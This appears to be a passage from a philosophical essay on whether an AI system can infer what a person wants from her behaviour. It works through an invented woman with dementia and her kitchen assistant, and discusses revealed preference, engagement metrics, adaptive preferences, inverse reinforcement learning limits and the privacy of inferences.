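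Hausman would keep the single ranking even in such cases. As Thoma (2021) describes his view in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, preferring one option to another means judging it better after taking every relevant consideration into account. Politeness is one of those considerations, so Ruth prefers no biscuit when Joan is there. This use of "prefer" is coherent, but it is less useful to an assistant doing Ruth's shopping, which might infer from her restraint that she no longer likes biscuits.

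### One more crisp

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly all the crisps. The host can't tell from this whether to refill the bowl, because the guest may love crisps or may be hoping that the host will move them out of reach. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, the host could be more confident that he wanted a refill.

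Their model divides a person into two decision-makers. System 1 reacts to whatever is in front of it, while system 2 looks ahead and at some point has had enough. Four numbers describe what happens when this person watches a series of short videos:

- v is the average value of a video to system 2, for as long as it is interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could have done in that time.
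- q is the probability, after each video, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that a video hooks system 1, so that she goes on to the next one without deciding to. The paper's word for this quality is "moreishness".

A session then has two phases. System 2 stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) videos, each of which leaves her better off by v − W. After that she keeps watching only until a video fails to hook system 1. This takes an average of p/(1 − p) further videos, and each costs her W, because she gets nothing from them and could have been doing something else. Adding the phases together gives:

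average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second line comes out negative, system 2 foresees this and she doesn't open the app.

Suppose Ruth watches gardening clips on a tablet, with v = 2 and W = 1. The table shows what happens as the app changes its selection.

| Selection of clips | p | q | Clips per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
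| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |

Two of these selections keep her watching for eight clips. One leaves her much better off than the original did and the other much worse off, but the company running the app can see only that sessions have grown from five clips to eight. If the company keeps raising p, sessions lengthen to ten clips, at which point she gains nothing from watching. If it raises p slightly further, she stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero benefit.

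The company in the model wants to make its users happy, but it fails because it assumes they want whatever they watch. Appealing to impulse isn't always harmful in the model. In another of the paper's examples, the clips that appeal to impulse are also more enjoyable, and welfare can rise along with engagement for a while before it falls.

The model makes a large assumption, that system 2's preferences are the real ones. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise behavioural economists for a similar habit. When people choose inconsistently, economists often treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences underneath. Infante and colleagues doubt that there is a consistent inner chooser to find. Their doubt seems fair in Ruth's case. She is no less herself enjoying a clip about roses at ten at night than she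 was when she planned an early night. The table is still a warning about session length, because a company that can't tell 2 from 8 doesn't know which of her preferences it is serving.

Delay can produce a similar conflict without any hook. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which a person counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value. Suppose cooking supper takes Ruth 4 units of effort and brings her 6 units of benefit the next morning, when she isn't dizzy. At breakfast both are in the future, so she halves them, gets 3 − 2 = 1, and intends to cook. At six o'clock the effort is immediate and counts in full, so she gets 3 − 4 = −1 and later makes toast instead. She can sincerely tell Helen every morning that she means to cook, and never do it. If this explains her behaviour, getting her to peel the potatoes at noon should make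 her more likely to cook.

Habit is simpler. Ruth may fill the kettle whenever she walks into the kitchen, without having weighed up anything at all.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Social media companies rank posts by predicting what people will reply to, share or linger over, so their records can be used to test on a large scale whether engagement matches what people want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. They recruited 806 users in the United States, who installed a browser extension. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They then mixed the two sets and asked the user, about each post, whether they wanted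 to see posts like it.

Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations (the typical spread of the ratings). For political posts, they instead rated the algorithm's choices lower, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those posts were also much angrier, by 0.75. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it.

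The study suggests that engagement is most misleading when posts provoke people. It doesn't show that engagement is useless as evidence, because the differences are small and the overall one favours the algorithm. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and rating twenty posts one by one is not much like scrolling.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty posts by what that person had said they wanted. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer posts from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The researchers could not tell whether people would have welcomed more polite posts from the other side, because they had only twenty posts per person to choose from. Still, a feed can match what people say they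 want and make them more insular.

### When accepting isn't choosing

People often leave things as they found them, which can look like a choice. Beshears and colleagues describe four American companies that changed how new employees joined the pension plan. When employees had to opt in, between 25 and 43 per cent had joined six months after starting. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86 and 96 per cent were in the plan. An economist who inferred preferences from these figures alone would mistake the effect of the default for a difference in how much the two groups wanted to save.

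One way round this is to remove the default. Another firm told new staff to say yes or no within 30 days. About 95 per cent did, and the share who joined was between the opt-in and opt-out figures.

If Ruth's assistant repeats last week's bread order unless she cancels it, and she never cancels, it will have four accepted orders on file after a month. The assistant wrote all four itself, so they don't show whether she wanted the bread. It would learn more by starting with an empty list and asking her what she needs.

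Complexity pushes people towards defaults as well. For every ten extra investment funds a pension plan offered, the share of employees who joined was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower. When two firms offered non-members a single ready-made option, participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points, even though they could still choose the others. If Helen has replaced Ruth's old cooker with one that has a touch screen and twelve programmes, Ruth may be making toast because the toaster is easier to use.

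People also choose badly when they are new to something. New credit-card holders pay about four times as much in fees as those with at least four years' experience, and paying a fee cuts the chance of paying it again the next month by a third. Few of the newcomers paid these fees because they valued paying late. Beshears and colleagues conclude that observers should give more weight to experienced choosers. This is sensible for credit cards but could mislead an observer when the chooser has dementia. Ruth may not remember how last Tuesday's supper turned out, so she may not learn from it. In two years the assistant will have a much longer record of her choices, but the latest ones may be a worse guide to her wishes than those she is making now.

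### Getting used to less

In each of these cases, Ruth has a wish that the log doesn't capture. People can also come to want less. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), wrote about people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Unlike people who deliberately learn to be content, they don't notice the change. Sen argued that people who live with lasting deprivation often limit their desires to what seems possible, so anyone who measures their welfare by satisfied desires will overestimate it. Martha Nussbaum described an Indian woman called Jayamma, who carried bricks for years at a kiln where men earned more for lighter work and only men could be promoted. Jayamma didn't protest because she accepted this as the way things were.

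Institutions can do this on a small scale. Suppose Ruth moves into a care home that serves supper at five and keeps the kitchen locked. In the first week she tries the kitchen door. By the sixth month she has stopped, and data from a sensor on the door would suggest that she has no interest in cooking. Asking her might not help, because she may sincerely say that she doesn't miss it.

Treating all such contentment as damage would be arrogant. Disabled people often rate their lives more highly than outsiders expect, and many object when philosophers explain their satisfaction away as adaptation. They are usually judging from experience of living with the disability, which the outsiders lack. Someone who gives up cooking at 84 may have found that she likes being cooked for.

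Elster offered a way to tell these cases apart. If a person turned against an option only because it was out of reach, her preference should change back when the option returns, whereas a preference she formed by trying both ways of living should last. The home could unlock the kitchen for a month, with someone on hand to help, and see whether Ruth goes in. If she does, that would be good evidence that she still wants to cook, but staying out would be weaker evidence that she doesn't, since by then she may have lost the skill or the confidence.

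### The assistant's own influence

Being observed can also change how people behave. Someone might give up a late-night snack because it would alert a relative who is monitoring them. An office worker whose employer counts active minutes can nudge the mouse to keep the count up. In both cases, the log records what the person wants the observer to see.

A system that acts on its conclusions may also go wrong by learning from the results of its own actions. Suppose the assistant notices that Ruth has tea seven times in ten, so it orders less coffee, and the jar is then empty one morning in three. She has to have tea on those mornings, and she still has it seven times in ten on the others. Her overall rate of tea drinking rises to 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.7) = 0.8, and the estimated preference rises from 0.85 to ln 4, or about 1.39. Her preference has not changed, but the assistant is now more confident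 and has more reason to cut the coffee order again.

Milli and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their own study. They used posts from followed accounts as a baseline meant to be free of the algorithm's influence, but people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them. After years of recommendations, nobody has a record of what a user would have chosen without them. The assistant in Ruth's kitchen could get such a record more easily by keeping the cupboard stocked with both drinks, whatever the user model contains, and spending a few pounds on coffee that might go stale.

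### What revealed preference does claim

Economists who defend revealed preference could accept all these examples. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), argued that economic theories are about choices and that only choices can test them. In their view, a theory drawn from psychology adds to economics only if it makes new predictions about what people will choose, which choice data can then test. When they say that an option is best for someone's welfare, they mean only that she would choose it, not that it would make her happy.

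Thoma defends a similar position on different grounds. On the behavioural reading, saying that someone prefers one outcome to another means that she chooses it, or would if she had the choice. Her motive might be craving, habit or duty, and the theory applies whichever it is. Thoma counts this as a strength, since people decide in many different ways and the same mathematics can describe all their choices, as well as those of rats and pigeons.

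In her own example, which is close to Ruth's, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although both are available on both days. She chooses tea on the second day because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. A flatmate who recorded only "coffee" and "tea" would find her inconsistent. He could fix this by describing the options more fully, as "coffee on a free day" and "tea before a meeting", and the same fix works for the example of the last biscuit.

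It also works for Sam and the wasabi, if the observer describes the options as Sam understood them, which means including some facts about her mind. Thoma accepts this and calls it "a limited mentalism" (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020), because it covers what people believe about their options but leaves out what moves them to choose. Beck replies that the two can't be kept separate. A kitchen has countless features, and only those that would change what the person does are worth describing. To pick them out, the observer must already know something about what she cares about. This seems right for Ruth, since nobody would think to record the height of the coffee shelf without some idea that she is afraid of falling.

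The defence works as an account of what economists can claim, and it helps show where the assistant went wrong. If "Ruth prefers a late snack" means only that she will probably make toast tonight, the entry is true whatever her reasons, and that is enough to justify buying bread. But the assistant also stopped reminding her about supper because of the entry. To justify that, it needed to know that she didn't want supper, and her making toast can't establish this, however we define "prefers".

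### People's words mislead too

Economists have good reasons to distrust what people say, so Ruth's words may not settle what her behaviour leaves open. People tend to say they would pay more for something than they do pay when the money is real, an error known as hypothetical bias. James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of this in 2005 and found a median ratio of 1.35 between the hypothetical and the real amounts, with some ratios far higher. Ruth, too, doesn't have to act on her words when she says "I want to keep cooking" in an armchair at three in the afternoon.

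People also say what they think the listener would like to hear. Because Helen worries, Ruth may tell her that she is cooking. Ruth may also refuse delivered meals because she suspects they are the first step towards a care home. She may say something different to Joan. The wording of a question, such as "You still like your cooked supper, don't you?", can also push her towards saying yes.

People can sincerely plan to do something and still not do it. At one company that Beshears and colleagues describe, two-thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of those said they would raise their contributions within two months, and almost none did. Their behaviour alone would suggest that they didn't really want to save more. It would be odd, though, to say only that American smokers prefer to smoke, when 70 per cent of them told government researchers that they wanted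 to quit and 41 per cent had stopped for at least a day in the past year while trying to.

Beshears and colleagues recommend treating what people say as data that a good theory of choice should explain, along with what they do. They note that people who are confident in a choice are more likely to have made a good one. In one study, investors who had picked cheap index funds were surer of their decision than those who had picked expensive ones. They also note that an observer can ask about a choice at any time, even hours before the person has to make it, but can observe behaviour only when it happens. The assistant could ask Ruth about supper at noon, and again at six when she is tired, without suggesting an answer. If at noon she wants to cook supper but at six she can't face it, she may need help with the cooking more than she needs another loaf.

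## Can enough observation settle what a person wants?

Helen could learn more about Ruth's taste in drinks by moving the coffee, and a care home could learn more about a resident's wish to cook by unlocking the kitchen. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no number of observations and experiments would let a system work out what a person wants unless it started with assumptions that observation can't supply.

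They make things as easy as possible for the observer by assuming that it already knows what the person would do in every situation. In their model, her behaviour comes from a reward function and a planner, as in inverse reinforcement learning, but the planner here is whatever turns rewards into actions, including her biases, confusions and slips. Write p for the planner, R for the reward function and π for the resulting behaviour:

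p(R) = π

The observer knows π and has to find both p and R. This is like trying to find two numbers when you know only that their product is 12.

### Ruth's evening walks

Suppose Ruth goes for a walk every dry evening and stays in every wet one. The table lists three possible explanations for this, each with the scores she gives her options and how she chooses between them.

| Explanation | Dry: walk | Dry: stay in | Wet: walk | Wet: stay in | How she chooses |
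|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 | Takes the highest score |
| Perverse | −2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | Takes the lowest score |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Walks if it is dry, whatever the scores |

A rational Ruth likes walking in dry weather and dislikes getting wet. A perverse Ruth hates dry walks and would love a wet one, but always picks the worse option. An indifferent Ruth follows a routine that has nothing to do with what she wants. All three go out on the same evenings, so observing when Ruth walks can't show which of them she is.

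Ruth would need very different help in each case. If she is rational, the assistant might remind her to take her keys. If she is perverse, it should lock the door on dry evenings and coax her out into the rain. If she is indifferent, nothing it does about her walks will matter to her.

An experiment would not show which of these explanations is right either. Suppose Helen buys Ruth a good raincoat and Ruth starts walking in the rain. If Ruth is rational, she must now enjoy wet walks, but if she is perverse, she must now hate them.

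The last row of the table could contain any numbers, because a planner that ignores the scores produces the same walks whatever they are. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's whole proof that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. They also cite a result that if an assistant cannot rule any out, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the greatest loss that any course of action could cause.

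### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

The perverse explanation is absurd, and an obvious response is to prefer simpler explanations, as scientists do when several theories fit the same data. This preference is known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something.

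Ruth's door sensor also recorded her going out at two in the morning twice in March. A sensible explanation is that she enjoys her evening walks and mistook the time on those two nights. The argument that we would not reach this explanation by choosing the simplest one has four steps.

First, no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. Anyone who has a program for the planner and the reward function can get the behaviour by adding one short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. With K for complexity and c for a small constant:

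K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c

Second, some silly explanations are barely longer than a description of the behaviour. A programmer can take the full description of what Ruth does, give 1 point to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and add a planner that picks the action with the highest score. On this explanation, Ruth wants exactly what she does, including walking at two in the morning. The indifferent explanation is just as short, since its planner is the description of her behaviour. Both are therefore close to the minimum length from the first step.

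Third, the sensible account of Ruth and its exact opposite are about equally simple. Adding two minus signs, one in front of the reward function and one in front of the planner, reverses any explanation without changing the behaviour it produces.

Fourth, the sensible explanation is probably longer than the silly ones, because it contains information that the behaviour doesn't. It has to specify which of Ruth's walks were mistakes and how serious each was. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much they will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible explanation of a shopper's behaviour would have to include the size of that difference. Cultures and individuals also disagree about what is rational, and some people change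 their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. A short rule therefore probably couldn't derive the sensible explanation from the behaviour.

The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express these small operations briefly. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character, but only if they already knew the answer. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't make the razor work either. The fourth step is a conjecture with only informal support. Even if it is wrong, the third step still leaves a sensible account of Ruth tied with its opposite.

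Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. People routinely judge what others want, and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions.

### Getting by on assumptions

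Even so, engineers have inferred preferences successfully. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that learned from drivers' journeys and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 per cent worldwide. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that it used 110 million trips and believe it is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. The system had to assume that drivers mostly choose routes that suit them. This assumption did no visible harm, because drivers plainly don't prefer traffic jams.

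The theorem therefore leaves inference intact where everyone accepts the same assumptions about what people are trying to do, but it undermines the claim that the data established those assumptions. That matters more in Ruth's flat than on a motorway, because people who know her well could disagree about which of her habits are choices and which are symptoms.

The most common assumption is that people are close to rational. This rules out the perverse explanation and makes experiments useful again. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an observer can recover a person's rewards, up to a constant, by watching her act in two sufficiently different environments. But such proofs assume that the person chooses rationally, with some noise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* challenges the idea that people approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences.

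A nearly correct model of how someone chooses may not be enough to infer what they want. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that very mild errors in the assumed model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say that he underestimated the work. A model that allows only for random errors gives no way to distinguish this explanation from the opposite one, that he overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

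Economists often also assume they know the value of one action in each situation. The table of Ruth's walks does this by scoring an evening at home as 0. Ruth would behave the same way if wet evenings indoors were lonely and worth −2 to her, and a wet walk were worth −5. But she would then accept an invitation to play bridge on such an evening if she valued it at −1, while an assistant relying on the table would expect her to refuse. Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous", because a model can fit someone's behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what they will do when circumstances change.

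Another reply is to learn a person's biases from tasks where her goal is known, then correct for those biases in other tasks. In tennis, for example, researchers assumed that professional players want to win the game, and used that assumption to infer what the players believed about where to aim their serves.

Shah and colleagues tested this reply on simulated agents that moved around a grid collecting rewards. Some of the agents were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted. The researchers inferred each agent's rewards, planned the best route for those rewards, and measured what share of the maximum true reward that route collected.

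| How the system modelled the agent's planning | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 80% |
| Learned it from tasks with known goals | 90% |
| Learned it, starting from near-rationality | 86% |
| Learned it, with neither kind of help | 3% |

Learning the agents' biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the method failed without known goals or a near-rational starting point, as expected from the theorem. The system also used a neural network to learn how an agent planned, and the network planned less precisely than an exact algorithm. For rational agents, the exact algorithm reached 98 per cent and the network only about 87. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. The known-goal version also had 7,000 examples to learn from, far more than Ruth will ever provide.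 It assumed that an agent makes the same kinds of mistake in every task, but Ruth may find her way to the post office without trouble and still lose her place in a recipe.

An observer could also look for evidence about what a person is thinking. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a very strong hand at poker and calls a bet from Bob. She may want his money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even better. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could read the code and see whether it estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. Brains don't have labelled variables, but psychology and medicine can still provide evidence. Ruth's doctor, for example, might know that people with her condition often lose their sense of time at night.

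All three replies depend on somebody deciding what counts as a mistake. Anyone who assumes Ruth is nearly rational has to decide how far from rational she is, and in what direction. Anyone who relies on known goals has to say what her goal was. Medical evidence might explain why she was awake and dressed at two in the morning, but it wouldn't show that going out was a mistake, since she might like the street when it is empty.

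### Watching someone who is still learning

People also make poor choices because they haven't yet found out what they like. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before settling on thrillers, so her early choices are weak evidence of her taste. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can infer from such a person's choices. The observer sees only what she chooses, while she also experiences how good each choice turns out to be.

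The learner is modelled in two ways. A no-regret learner may choose badly at first, but the average gap between her choices and the best available one shrinks towards zero. A Boltzmann learner follows the noisily rational model, and her estimates of how good the options are become accurate over time.

Ruth, for example, can walk along the canal, past the shops or through the park, and she tries all three before settling on the canal. If she is a no-regret learner, the observer can identify her best walk simply by predicting that she values only the last walk she took. The observer then copies her choices one step behind, so its predictions improve as her choices do, and its total loss is at most 1 more than hers on a scale where the best and worst walks differ by at most 1.

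The assistant can't learn how Ruth ranks the other walks. The proof uses a learner who picks the same option every time. If Ruth always walks by the canal, she may like all three walks equally or care only for the canal, and her choices are the best possible in both cases. No method of prediction can be right in both. If the canal path floods, the assistant won't know whether to suggest the park.

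A Boltzmann learner reveals more because she keeps taking her less favoured walks occasionally. Suppose Ruth takes 30 walks, going along the canal 20 times, past the shops 8 times and through the park twice. With the noise parameter b set to 1, she prefers the canal to the shops by ln(20/8), about 0.92, and the shops to the park by ln(8/2), about 1.39. She took some of these walks while she was still learning which ones she liked, but these early walks count for less as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks towards zero if she learns fast enough.

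The guarantee applies only after she has tried every option, and it is weak for options she rarely takes. The observer also has to know b in advance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their Boltzmann model leaves out the limits on human reasoning, since it requires the learner's estimates to become exact. Both models also assume that experience makes people better at getting what they want, which may not be true of someone with dementia.

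### Asking people to correct the model

In principle, the theorem also applies to asking. An observer who knew everything Ruth would do would also know how she would answer any question, and if she were perverse enough, she would always say the opposite of what she wanted. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, give a short proof that a direct declaration can settle a preference that passive records leave open, but the declaration has to be sincere. Still, whenever people talk to Ruth, they assume that she usually means what she says. She can also answer a question about her reasons, whereas her walks only show when she went out.

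Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, measured what this kind of answer adds. Any two films differ in thousands of ways, so a choice between them doesn't show which difference mattered. People usually guess sensibly. If a student picks Brown University over Penn State, they suppose she wanted small classes, not the university that comes first in the alphabet. The researchers used a language model to generate such reasons for choosing between many pairs of options, then to condense them into ten named dimensions, such as humour and emotional depth for films, or privacy and moral integrity for moral dilemmas.

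In one experiment, 450 people judged which of two actions in a dilemma was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people picked which of two films they would rather watch. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups, and each person made 20 choices. One group only chose. The other two groups saw three inferences the software had drawn about them after each choice, such as that they weren't keen on action films. One of these groups could keep or remove each inference. The other could set it to one of five levels, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

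The researchers then tested how well a model predicted each of a person's choices when fitted to that person's other choices. The first row of the table compares the named dimensions with ten random ones. The other rows show what feedback added to a model that already used the named dimensions.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions, choices only | +8.1 | +6.8 |
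| Keeping or removing inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Moving inferences along five levels | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The largest gains came from the language model's assumptions, made before anyone was asked about their reasons. Feedback added less, and keeping or removing inferences about films produced no detectable gain, since the −0.7 difference could easily be chance. Feedback helped most when the model had only a few choices to learn from, and less as that number grew.

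Even these gains depended on adjusting the model afterwards with data from other participants. With the settings the software used during the experiment, keeping or removing inferences improved accuracy on dilemmas by 1.8 points. The other three gains from feedback were between 0.1 and 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

The software showed everyone who had given feedback two summaries of their preferences, one that used the feedback and one that didn't. On average, both groups preferred the summary that used it and rated its predictions as more accurate. The preference was about twice as strong for films as for dilemmas, even though using the feedback hadn't improved predictions of people's film choices.

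They may have liked the profile only because they had helped to write it. Or the profile may have described something real that their choices didn't show, such as a wish to watch more serious films than they usually pick. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because it tested the profiles only against more choices. By that standard, Ruth's statement that she wants to cook supper would be useless if she went on making toast. If a correction improves prediction, that is good evidence that it captured something, but if it doesn't, the person may still have been right about herself.

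Participants also had limited control. The language model chose the ten dimensions, and the software selected a level for each inference before anyone saw it. A person could reject the claim that she loved humour, but she couldn't add that she had picked the comedy because her sister was in it.

### Whose mistake was it?

If Ruth's assistant has to classify her 2 a.m. walks, someone will have decided how. A developer may have programmed it to treat rare events as noise, or any night-time exit by someone with dementia as confusion. Or Helen may have ticked a box during installation. Either of them could be right, but nobody can tell from the sensor data, and Ruth may not know that anyone has made the decision.

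More observation would not give the person being observed a say, because the assistant treats whatever she does as further evidence and interprets it by rules that other people have set. If the assistant locks the door at night and she rattles the handle, it can record this as a wish to go out or as another sign of confusion.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a reason not to treat a person's own view as final, which is that people's judgements about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. But Helen's and the developer's judgements are no more likely to be stable. The two of them also have less at stake, because Ruth is the one who will live behind the locked door.

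The assistant could tell her the next morning that she went out at two, and ask whether she meant to. If she says she thought it was evening, the walk was a mistake by her own account, and a large clock by the door might be all she needs. If she says she couldn't sleep and wanted some air, she may need a torch. If she doesn't remember going out, she can still say what she would like the assistant to do next time.

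## Is it wrong to infer what people want without asking them?

Ruth turns on her oven every Thursday morning before Joan comes for tea. On Sundays, when Helen visits, she leaves it off and goes to bed early afterwards. Suppose her kitchen assistant infers that she would rather see Joan than Helen, and stores this in its user model. Suppose too that Ruth agreed to let it log her oven, and that nobody ever reads or uses the entry. If she still has a complaint, it must be about the conclusion itself.

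The argument that she does have one runs as follows:

1. People have a claim over what others learn about their minds.
2. Inferring a wish from someone's conduct can infringe that claim as surely as reading about it in her diary.
3. Ruth has not waived the claim.

So the inference wrongs her unless something justifies it. A claim here means a moral right against other people, whether or not it is also a right under data protection law.

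### A claim over one's own mind

Philosophers who believe in a right to privacy disagree about what it protects. On control accounts, it protects people's control over information about themselves. *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (Rumbold and Wilson, 2018) uses Andrei Marmor's version, which bases the right on our interest in having a reasonable measure of control over how we present ourselves, including showing different sides of ourselves to different people. Ruth may be cheerful with Helen and frank with Joan, and she could not keep this up if Helen saw the entry.

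On access accounts, people lose privacy only when someone learns something about them. In *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, Munch gives the example of a diary, whose writer loses privacy because the reader learns facts from it. A thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson favours this account. Suppose Ruth's neighbour buys an X-ray device that can see into her safe, but leaves it in its box. Ruth can no longer control whether he looks, so a simple control account implies that he has already violated her privacy. Most people would say he doesn't violate it until he switches the device on.

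The two accounts differ on whether Ruth loses privacy if nobody reads the entry. On an access account, she loses none until a person opens the file, unless the software itself counts as knowing something. On a control account, she has already lost some, because other people can now read a sentence about her feelings that she doesn't know exists. The control account seems closer to the truth here because the assistant, unlike the neighbour's device, has already inferred something about Ruth, and a person would only have to read it.

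Thomson doubted that there is a separate right to privacy. In *The Right to Privacy* (1975), she argued that anyone who violates someone's privacy also violates another right, such as a property right. For example, a burglar who opens a safe to look at a picture violates the owner's rights over the picture. She added that nobody has a right that others not know a given fact. If Thomson is right, Ruth has rights over her diary but not over the fact that she prefers Joan's company, and the first premise is false.

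Marmor agrees with Thomson that what matters is mostly how someone gets the information, but he still thinks privacy is a distinct right. In the same spirit, we can revise the premise to say that people have a claim that others not find out certain things about them in certain ways. This explains why Ruth has no complaint if she blurts the truth out to Helen herself. It also makes the second premise harder to defend, because we now have to show that inference is one of the wrongful ways of finding out.

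Even the repaired claim does not cover some conclusions. Rumbold and Wilson exclude judgements of character, since it is up to the people who deal with Ruth to decide whether she is generous. A wish seems different, because Ruth can tell Joan about it and keep it from Helen.

### The oven and the diary

Holder (2020) describes how the American retailer Target concluded from a young woman's shopping that she was pregnant, as part of a scheme to time its coupons to customers' due dates.

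Rumbold and Wilson argue that an inference can infringe someone's privacy even when the data are public. In 2014 the British and Irish charity Samaritans launched Radar, an app that scanned the public tweets of people its users followed and alerted the users to signs of distress. It did not tell the people whose tweets it scanned. The charity said privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public, but it withdrew the app within nine days, after an angry response. Rumbold and Wilson reject the charity's defence, but they don't say whether Radar violated anyone's rights.

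Rumbold and Wilson make their case with an invented actress, Annabel, who posts her DNA online to encourage medical research. She doesn't realise that a geneticist could use it to diagnose the rare disorder she has been hiding. A geneticist does so and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson say that she waived her right over the DNA but not over the diagnosis, because she never intended to reveal it. More surprisingly, they accept that if Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and tried to deduce her illness from her stories, he would infringe her right even if he told nobody.

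The duty covers only what we have reason to think the person would want to keep private. It doesn't apply when we can't help drawing the conclusion, as when a friend who claims to have spent the summer training as a chef serves a poor coq au vin. Infringing a right can also be justified, as when a detective looks into a suspect's private life. Rumbold and Wilson use "violate" only for infringements that are wrong all things considered.

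*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) defends the opposite view, that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's privacy. In Mainz's example, Smith tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, without realising that this reveals his kidneys don't work. Tom obtained the information legitimately and only reasoned from it, so Mainz can't see how he could have wronged Smith. Mainz also argues that Rumbold and Wilson's view has absurd consequences. In a second example, Tim knows that owners of a certain pickup truck mostly vote Republican, and his neighbour Jones wants to keep his vote private. On Rumbold and Wilson's view, Tim would apparently have to put his fingers in his ears when Jones starts talking about his new truck.

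The truck example shows that a duty to avoid inferences could become ridiculous. But the argument about Tom assumes that drawing the conclusion is legitimate, which Rumbold and Wilson deny. Mainz also makes a concession. If Tom had asked about the dialysis because he knew what he could infer from it, and knew that Smith didn't realize this, Mainz would be willing to say that Tom got the information by deception, and his principle would then not cover Tom. A company that sells a kitchen assistant as a reminder service, but designs it to work out how its owners feel about their families, is in much the same position.

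In *Untangling Privacy*, Skopek distinguishes losing privacy, which depends on the outcome, from having it violated, which depends on how the outcome came about. If Helen notices that there are never any scones on Sundays and draws a conclusion, Ruth has lost some privacy, but Helen may have done nothing wrong. Skopek uses the distinction to challenge the common view that inferring personal information violates privacy rights. It also shows a weakness in the comparison with the diary. Someone who reads Ruth's diary may learn the same thing as someone who studies her oven log, but the diary reader also opened a book they knew they shouldn't open.

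The two may not learn the same thing, either. *Don't Look* (Munch, 2021) examines statistical inferences, which apply what is true of most people to one person. For example, if most people who bake for only one of their visitors prefer that visitor, and Ruth bakes only for Joan, then Ruth probably prefers Joan. Such reasoning can justify some confidence, but perhaps never outright belief.

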